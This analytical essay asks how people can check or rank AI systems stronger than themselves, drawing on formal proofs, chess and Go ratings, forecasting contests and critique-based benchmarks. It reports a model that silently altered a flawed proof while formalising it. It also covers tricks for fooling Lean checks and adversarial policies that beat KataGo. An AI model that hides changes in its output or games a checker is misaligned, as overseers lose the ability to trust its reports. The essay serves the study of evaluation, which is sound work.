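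In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that has unlimited power and may lie. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that such questioning can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. These are the yes/no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The theorem, written IP = PSPACE, covers questions such as who wins certain board games with perfect play, even though the verifier could never examine every line of play.

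The central trick is easiest to see in a simpler case. A prover claims that a known polynomial *f* in 100 variables adds up to a total *K* over all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The verifier cannot add that many terms, so the two proceed as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial *g* in one variable, which is supposed to be the sum with the first variable left open.
2. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = *K*, picks a random number *s*, and asks the prover to justify the value *g*(*s*) in the same way, now with one variable fewer.
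3. After 100 rounds every variable has a value, and the verifier calculates *f* at that single point.

If *K* is false, the prover can pass the first check only by sending a false *g*. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so at a random *s* the false *g* almost certainly gives a wrong value, which the prover must then defend. With arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, a false total passes every check with probability at most 100*d*/*p*. For *d* = 10 and *p* above 2¹⁰⁰, that is less than one in 10²⁷.

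These theorems ensure that the verifier will rarely accept a false claim, but a real system may be unable to prove a true one, because Shamir's honest prover may need an astronomical amount of computation to answer the verifier's questions. A failure to convince the verifier therefore does not show that the answer was wrong. The verifier must also keep its random choices hidden until the prover has committed itself. The original question must have an exact mathematical form, which excludes questions such as whether a patient has a tumour, whether a treatment will work or whether an essay is any good. Proposals to have two systems debate before a judge try to address some of these questions by having each system look for errors in the other's case.

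### What Lean checks and what people must check

Research mathematics mostly lacks certificates that are as easy to check as a factorization. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement. Two earlier benchmarks included only problems whose answer is a concrete object, such as a graph, that a program can test. This excluded most of mathematics, and even among the problems included, the makers of one benchmark estimate that 10–40% have no solution of the required form.

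A formal proof is a certificate for a general statement. In Lean, a proof is a long expression, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every part of it follows from fixed logical rules. Because the kernel checks the finished expression, the AI system that wrote the proof and any software that helped don't need to be reliable. A reader can therefore trust a proof of 17 million lines by relying on the kernel, which is small enough for specialists to read.

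The examiner still has to guard against tricks. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a submission could redefine a term in the conjecture so that it becomes trivially true, assume the result as an axiom, or switch off the kernel's check. They use a tool called Comparator, which compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and reruns the whole proof through the kernel. The examiner must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment in which they run.

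Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, objects that somebody must then verify the verifier, and so on without end. This does rule out complete certainty, but an examiner can rerun a proof through a second kernel that other people wrote, and a false proof would have to exploit a fault in both to pass. Epoch AI assumes that Lean has bugs but expects them to let a false proof through extremely rarely.

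A bigger risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant. For example, the claim "if *n* − 5 = 0, then *n* = 5" for natural numbers *n* is true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean, where subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A system could "disprove" the claim, and the kernel would correctly accept the disproof. Only a person who knows the intended question can catch this mismatch. Checking the statement is much less work than reading the proof, since a statement may take only a few lines, but nobody could do it for a question that people do not understand.

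A Lean proof also does not show that the accompanying article is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

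They found similar mismatches in the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, that OpenAI announced in September 2026. For example, one estimate in the article requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They do not claim that the article is wrong. Hansen told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who hopes to learn the argument from the article, even though an examiner who only wants to know whether the system proved the theorem can ignore it.

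### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from a model it had not released. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. If each group has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and about 216 do not.

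For the formalised results, people mainly need to check that the statements are the intended ones. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that Lean cannot establish whether a result is new or whether it matters, so people have to judge that too. Some of the statements should be fairly easy to check, because OpenAI's release includes proofs for many of the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's benchmark. The benchmark's formal statements date from August, so anyone can test whether the proofs establish those same statements.

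Until somebody reads the unformalised results, we have only the claims of OpenAI and its model that they are correct. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the sign error. According to Fakti, a company representative said OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification.

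By late November, outside checking seems to have produced mostly individual opinions. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them. Another mathematician could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

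We would learn more from a random audit. If referees checked 30 unformalised results chosen at random and found no errors, we could be 95% confident that fewer than a tenth of the unformalised results were wrong. That assumes the referees catch every error, which is optimistic. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of published mathematical papers contain errors.

Even if every manuscript were correct, the collection would be a poor measure of progress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had faced about 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 suggests a success rate of around 9%, but OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to list the problems the model failed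 to solve, but it hasn't done so. Without that list, nobody outside OpenAI can give the next model the same test.

### Knowing that without knowing why

Some certified results are easy to check but still puzzling. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of single entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, had found a method that uses complex numbers and takes 48. Mathematicians already knew methods with fewer multiplications, but those fail when the entries are themselves matrices, so they can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices as Strassen's can.

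The check uses only school algebra. Each of the 16 entries of the result could contain any of 256 products of an entry from the first matrix and an entry from the second. That gives 4,096 coefficients to check, of which 64 must be 1 and the rest 0. A computer can expand the 48 multiplications and confirm every coefficient almost instantly.

Meyer, in *That Unsettling Feeling When AI Works but We Don't Understand Why*, writes that neither AlphaEvolve nor the people who built it can explain why 48 multiplications are enough. He gives no source for this, and explanation is a matter of degree. Mathematicians were still publishing attempts to explain Strassen's trick decades after he found it. But the 4,096 coefficients certainly don't explain why 48 multiplications are enough. They show that this method works, but not whether 47 would do.

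Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that scientists need theories they can understand so that they can extend them, argue about them and know when they fail. This is a serious worry for a theory that has only predicted every experiment so far. It is less serious for the matrix method, because the coefficients cover every possible pair of 4×4 matrices, leaving no untested case in which the method could fail.

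Philosophers debated this question long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof needed a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians could not *survey* this proof, meaning they could not check each step for themselves. They had to trust that a machine had worked correctly, so he thought they knew the theorem roughly as people know the result of an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admired a genius named Simon so much that they came to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

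Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way of checking a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. That year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and that trusting a person to calculate correctly also depends on experience. The objection weakened further in 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean, so readers no longer had to trust programs written for this one problem.

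The replies seem right about certainty. A careful reader of a long proof can also make mistakes, and probably makes more than a well-tested kernel. In 2026, the counterpart of Tymoczko's Martians is the reader who accepts an unformalised manuscript because a strong model wrote it. A Lean proof, by contrast, lets the reader trust the checker without trusting the system under test. It cannot supply the insight that people hope to get from reading a proof. That is a loss to mathematics, but an examiner who only has to mark the answer right or wrong does not need that insight.

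### Letting the system set the exam

If people run out of hard questions, perhaps a stronger system could write some. *Measuring ASI*, an essay from early 2026, proposes that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far smarter than people, should write an exam for human experts. The experts must fail it even with their usual tools, the answers must be easy to verify and understand once revealed, and the system must have the answer key. The essay claims that any system able to write such an exam is "obviously" an ASI.

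It isn't obvious, because an ordinary laptop can meet these conditions by multiplying two large primes to generate a factoring problem. Commenters on a later post, *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, raised similar objections. One noted that people can easily build problems around a solution they already know, and another that a test could require us to invert a hash, a function designed to be easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse.

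A fourth condition, added to the original essay to exclude such tricks, requires the system to be able to solve its own exam without the key. This excludes the laptop, which could not recover the primes if it deleted them. To enforce the condition, a fresh copy of the system could take the exam without access to the first one's notes.

The author also tried the idea on two models, and both relied on private knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked people to find a particular 20-word sentence it had composed, whose initials, Scrabble score and character codes had to match given values. The printed sentence fails this test because its codes should add up to 14,048, but the capital letter at the start brings the total to 14,016. Claude Opus 4.6 offered a list of words that supposedly followed a hidden rule, then stated a rule that the first word broke. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these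 failures are weak evidence about what is possible now, but they do show that the examiner has to check the answer key.

Showing that no person can answer a question is even harder. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution.

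Even if a system meets all four conditions, this shows only that it can do at least one thing that people cannot, which falls well short of superintelligence. For example, AlphaEvolve is a specialised search system, yet it beat a record that had stood for 56 years with an answer that anyone can verify. The exam would also be a poor way to compare systems, because each would write its own questions and could choose ones that suited it. It would be better to give every system the same open problems, chosen by people who know how hard others have already tried to solve them.

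### Counting certified answers on a fixed set of problems

A single certificate shows that a system solved a particular problem. To show that the system solves more such problems than its predecessor, examiners need to choose a fair set of problems in advance, test both systems under the same conditions, and report every failure. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős run of September 2026 comes close to meeting this standard. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty before the five models attempted them. Besides the single attempt and $300 budget already described, the rules allowed 72 hours of working time and no human help.

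The winner, GPT-6 Astra, lost a point because the researchers had fixed the rules in advance. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers used an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half the real ones. Astra's failed attempts had therefore cost $545–572 each. The researchers recalculated every cost and counted only solutions that cost $300 or less. This excluded a disproof of Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931, because it had cost $405.

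Astra certainly solved the two problems that gave it a final score of 2 to 0, and it seems to solve them reliably. Counting later, less systematic attempts, it succeeded in all six tries at one and all four at the other, for under $300 each time. The other four models each tried both problems once and failed. It is less clear whether Astra would solve a larger share of similar problems than they would. If Astra and an equally good system differed on just two problems, both differences would favour Astra one time in four. The problems also overlap in subject. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and Adamczewski and Bloom concede that one new insight might conceivably solve all seven.

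Requiring a Lean proof almost removes the risk that a wrong answer earns a mark, but it also introduces a bias, because a correct answer can lose a mark if the system fails to formalise it. A system that solves ten problems but formalises only two of the solutions would score lower than one that solves six and formalises three. The score therefore measures the ability to formalise solutions as well as find them. Formalising may be becoming less of a burden for the strongest systems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and only 17 more to formalise and verify it.

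Human marking avoids this bias but takes a lot of work. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, thirty referees reviewed 39 ordinary written proofs, with two or three referees for each. They would have to repeat the process for every new system, and they could mark only proofs they could follow.

A set of open problems also becomes a weaker test as people and machines solve them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, two months after the first run. Later models may have been trained on those solutions. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop every problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all the models on the rest. If a future model's data ran to the end of October, that would leave at most 51 problems, on which none of the first five models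 scored a point.

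## Can contests and later events show which system is better?

People can rank chess programs far stronger than any human by having them play each other, even though proving that a particular move is best would usually require searching an astronomical number of continuations. Forecasts and untested recipes also can't be checked in advance, but the event or experiment eventually shows whether the forecast was right or the recipe works.

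### Ranking chess engines

Manheim imagines researchers in 1970 who measure chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. The grades would have matched the programs' strength well for decades, but would have started to fail in the late 1990s because grandmasters don't always prefer the moves that win. A decade later every engine was better than the best humans, so the grades would have meant nothing. The results of games between engines remained informative throughout. Jeannot observes that people trust an engine's move because the engine wins, not because they understand the move.

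The usual way to turn results into a ranking is the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess around 1960. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the predicted average score is:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player with a 400-point rating lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and so should collect about 91 points from 100 games. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the largest possible change is 20 rating points, the stronger player gains 1.8 for a win and loses 18.2 for a defeat.

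Three features of chess let a contest show which system is better. Both sides accept the same rules. Anyone who knows what checkmate is can see who won, even if they could not follow the moves. And because a new engine can always play its predecessor, the opponent can be as strong as the player. This keeps the test from becoming too easy, the way FrontierMath's hardest tier did.

The ratings have weaknesses, though. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change nothing, and a rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of players used to calculate it. The developers of KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go, rate its successive versions from about two million games. They warn on the KataGo training site that the ratings may be mildly inflated because the versions play only each other.

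Frequent draws shrink the rating gap between two systems. A chess engine that wins 10 games out of 100 and draws the other 90 scores 0.55, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo points, although it never lost. If two engines always draw, their ratings cannot show which is stronger. Organisers of engine tournaments address this by starting games from openings that favour one side and having each engine play both sides.

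Small differences also take many games to measure. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), which compares programs for a digital card game, reports that a win rate measured over 1,000 games was uncertain by plus or minus three percentage points. For two evenly matched players, that is about plus or minus 20 rating points.

The rating formula's most serious weakness is that it assumes strength is a single number. If A is 400 points above B and B is 400 above C, the formula predicts that A will score 0.99 against C, even if they have never played each other. But if three players behave like rock, paper and scissors, each always beating one opponent and losing to the other, they all end up with the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts an even match for every pair. KataGo's developers use a variety of versions in their rating games to avoid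 this problem.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

Such circles can occur even among very strong players, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed for Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. While planning its moves, this attacker could consult the copy to predict its replies. The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked that trick with an extra rule and repeated the training. The new attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

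KataGo chooses a move by looking ahead, and its developers measure the amount of looking ahead in *visits* per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

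Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. In a pool of only KataGo and the attacker, the attacker would be rated more than 600 points above KataGo. Adding a few amateurs would create a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attacker. People can also copy the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would make a human professional practically unbeatable.

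KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023. But after further training against the repaired versions, the attacker won 47% of games against that same version at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions and two other repairs. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, in case the old type was to blame. They trained new attackers against each repaired program.

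| Repaired program | Wins by newly trained attackers |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91% at 512 visits, with a new trick; 65% at 4,096 visits, with a ring |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 visits, by a different attacker |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The repairs helped somewhat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research on the website of the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 visits. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Still, each repaired program lost most of its games to some new attacker at one or more settings. The new attacker usually used a variant of the ring that a human would find no harder than the original.

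Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *ResTNet*. Mixing the old and new types of network reduced the attacker's success rate from 70% to 24% in games that began from 24 set openings. However, they used small networks trained on amateurs' games and tested them only against the existing attacker. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack is easy, so the new program should be tested against an attacker trained to beat it. KataGo's developers added a stronger version in April 2026, but its rating comes from games against other KataGo versions, so we can learn little from it about this weakness.

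The attacker is very good at beating KataGo, but that does not make it better at Go. Its wins do show the problem with treating a rating as a measure of intelligence. A record of wins is evidence about how a system handles the positions that the pool's members tend to produce, and ordinary opponents almost never produced the ring. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the flaw before them. By the working definition of "more intelligent", which requires success on more varied problems beyond those tested, KataGo is far ahead of any amateur overall but fails at one type of problem that amateurs can solve. KataGo was still better than the other players in its pool, but that did not rule out this failure.

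An examiner could therefore also report the system's score against an opponent trained with a stated amount of computation to beat it. This score can distinguish systems that perform about equally in ordinary games. In the card-game study, programs that were closely matched against each other scored 28 points apart against opponents trained to beat them, although the researchers ran only one such test per program.

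Comparing systems this way requires a game that one of them can win. Two systems that diagnose patients or design bridges have no natural way to play each other, although Marro and colleagues hope to build similar ratings from disputes over answers.

### Waiting for the event

Nobody can score a probability forecast until the outcome is known. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to do it. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, squared. The *Brier score* is the average of these squared errors over all forecasts, and lower is better. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not, the squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.065. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25.

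The rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so misstating the chance worsens the score on average. The second term comes from luck alone and is the same for everyone. The examiner does not need to know *q* or understand how the forecaster chose *p*, so in principle the score works just as well for a system whose reasoning nobody can follow.

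AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

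The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a writer who works with one of the start-ups calls such wins "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Rankings also depend heavily on who takes part in earnest. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, reports that one of its own bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, but also 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

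Stricter comparisons are less favorable to AI, though they are also older. Metaculus set a team of its best human forecasters against a team of the best bots every quarter from the third quarter of 2024 to the second of 2025. The humans led every time, and three of the four leads were too large to put down to chance. In May 2026, the humans were still ahead of every individual bot on Metaculus's running leaderboard.

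Results from ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, point the other way. The test compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so equally accurate forecasters would quite often show a gap at least as large as the one observed. This is compatible with parity but doesn't prove it, because the test would often miss a small real gap.

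Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But the institute itself lists the age of the human data as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

The other objection concerns copying. On some questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculates that by 11 August no entrant, not even the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price it was given. So an entrant can do well on these questions by repeating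 the price, much as the system in the earlier exam did by copying the key. Beating the price would be better evidence of ability than matching the humans.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* assumes that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. They do seem about equal to top individual humans when forecasting a few months ahead, but the evidence that they are clearly better is weak.

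Part of the reason is that luck hides small differences. Suppose every event in a tournament has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The worse forecaster gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level would require about 660 independent questions. If the worse forecaster said 65%, it would require about 2,600. A seasonal tournament has far fewer questions than that, and forecasters become harder to rank as they get closer to the true chances.

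Forecasting questions are rarely independent. According to Astral Codex Ten, in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set in mathematics, that year. They have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts regard this as one big correlated mistake, since a forecaster who is wrong about the overall pace of progress will be wrong on many questions at once. A hundred such questions may therefore provide little more information than a handful.

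Forecasts also take time to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people to forecast long-term risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score them on only 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and it found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. An examiner can avoid the wait by asking a model about past events that happened after its training data ended. But the articles the model searches may reveal the outcome, and *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusts several claims of superhuman forecasting for this reason.

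### Trying the recipe

Experiments can also test answers that come without an explanation. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues published *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. They used Evo, a family of models that learn patterns in DNA much as language models learn patterns in text, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Each genome had roughly 5,000 letters, and no biologist could tell by reading one whether it would work. The researchers tested around 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Several of these grew better than the natural virus used as the template.

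Evo generated the sequences, but people did much of the work that made success possible. They chose a small, well-studied virus as the template and gave the models extra training on its relatives. They also wrote the filters used to select sequences for testing, built the DNA and ran the experiments. The 16 successes therefore reflect the combined contribution of the models, the filters and the researchers' judgement. To measure the models' contribution, researchers would have to put designs from a simpler method through the same filters and the same laboratory.

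If one model produced 16 working viruses from 300 designs and a later model produced 25, the difference could be due to chance, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. A failed design is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because a laboratory mistake can ruin a good design.

Measured outcomes may also leave the ability in question untested. Manheim gives the example of driverless cars, which he says already have fewer accidents than human drivers. But they keep to the speed limit, so their record cannot show whether they could drive safely much faster than people can.

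### Choices that nobody can replay

If two systems give a government opposite advice, the government can follow only one. A forecast such as "if you do this, unemployment will fall" can be scored only if the government does it. Even then, a correct forecast does not show that the advice was good. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The right answer might be yes because a bad economy made voters turn to the Democrats. The forecast would then be correct even if voting for them did not hurt the economy.

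About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but still rate the systems below the best superforecasters. To test questions about causes, the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on as often as they like, so they can observe alternative outcomes, which they can't do with real events. However, a system that predicts Freeciv well may not give good advice about a real economy.

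When the same choice comes up many times, a randomised trial can serve a similar purpose. A ministry could try a teaching method in half of its schools and compare them with the rest. Such a trial isn't possible for a decision that a country makes only once, such as whether to sign a peace treaty.

Long horizons make it harder to tell which system is better. Astral Codex Ten identifies only one study of 25-year forecasts, and it covers only humans. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told the Hindustan Times that people probably still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. Suppose a government adopted a system's fifty-year plan and the country prospered. People in 2076 would know how the plan had turned out, but they would have no record of the same years under the rival system's plan, which might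 have gone better.

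## Can weaker judges settle disputes between stronger systems?

A mathematician who could never check all of a fifty-page proof may still be able to decide whether one line follows from the line before, once a rival system claims that it doesn't. This may let people identify a mistake in a proof, even though proofs can't be tested against each other and no later event will show whether one is right. Marro and colleagues base their replacement for ordinary benchmarks on the difference in effort between checking a whole proof and checking one disputed step.

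A *witness of error* is a specific sign that an answer is wrong, which someone can check by looking at a small part of the answer. Examples are a counterexample to one step of a proof or a test that a program fails. An *adjudicator* decides whether one claimed error is real, without grading the whole answer. If the error is real, the answer is wrong. If the critics find no error, the answer may still contain one they missed.

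### An exam that the candidates write and mark

The method is called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, and it works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model may attack the question as badly posed or the author's answer as wrong. One successful attack removes the question.
3. Each of the other models tries to answer the surviving questions. A model that gives up loses.
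4. The question's author either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or claims that it contains an error.
5. The two models may argue about the claim for up to five turns each. The models that are not involved then vote on it.
6. A unanimous vote settles the matter. If the vote is split, human adjudicators decide, and the case is void if they can't.

In one case, an answer used the name "trace norm" for a quantity that is really the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. Both measure the size of an infinite matrix, but the trace norm adds up its singular values and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm uses their squares. The critic pointed out the error and the answering model conceded. Five of the six voting models upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 voted against it, although it wrote that the critique was valid. Because the vote was split, the case went to people, who needed to know the two definitions but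 did not have to mark the rest of the answer.

The researchers turn wins and losses into scores with this formula:

Pr(answer survives) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*))

Here β is the answering model's strength. The author's strength, α, combines its skill at writing hard questions and at finding errors in the answers. The term δ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. An answer has a 50% chance of surviving when β equals α + δ, 73% when β is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Elo ratings use the same curve, and one unit here equals about 174 Elo points. The method estimates difficulty from which models fail, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard.

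The experiment used eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to four of the best from late 2025. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352. Pairing each question with the seven other models gave 2,464 pairs of question and answerer, of which 1,897 remained after the attacks on the questions. The human adjudicators all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and they spent about 90 person-hours on the work.

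The scores predicted the results on questions left out of the calculation with 92% accuracy, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result. They also had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the models' results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. Much of that correlation could come from the gap between the four models that scored 89–96% on AIME and the four that scored 6–20%. A method that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.76.

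Marro and colleagues also tested whether weak models could replace the human adjudicators. Whichever model they used, the new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the original. But people had ruled on only 44 disputes about answers, about 2% of the cases used for the scores, so replacing them could hardly have changed the ranking.

A more informative check used the verdicts of a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for the truth. By that standard, the eight models' answers were right between 16% and 99% of the time, while their verdicts on critiques agreed with GPT-5.4's 88–96% of the time. GPT-3.5 was the worst at answering but agreed on 95% of critiques. This supports the idea that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. But a judge can reach high agreement without any skill. In the main experiment, a judge who upheld every critique without reading it would have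 matched 566 of the 576 unanimous verdicts.

### What survival leaves open

Answering models won 1,226 times, and in 1,201 of those cases (about 98%) the answer was marked "correct" because a single critic, the question's author, claimed no error. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed a real error. The results don't show which happened, which is why α combines question-writing and error-finding in one number.

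A less accurate system can get a higher score than a more accurate one if its errors are harder to find. Suppose correct answers always survive criticism, a system is right on a share *m* of the questions, and critics catch a share *c* of its errors. Its survival rate is then *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*). A system that is right on 75% of questions and has 90% of its errors caught survives 77.5% of the time. One that is right on only 60%, but has only half its errors caught, survives 80% of the time.

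The researchers looked for missed errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. If two of them contradict each other, at least one is wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 4.2% of 3,779 pairs, mostly in pairs that included a weak model. Among the four strongest models the rate was at most 0.4%. The low rate is encouraging, but the comparison would not reveal an error that both answers share. The strongest model in the pool also has an advantage, because only the model that wrote the question critiques its answer, and that model is always weaker.

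The rules also let a critic object that an answer is too obscure to check, and the answerer loses if the adjudicators agree. This is reasonable in an ordinary exam, but on questions beyond human grasp, a system could lose with a correct answer because nobody could follow it.

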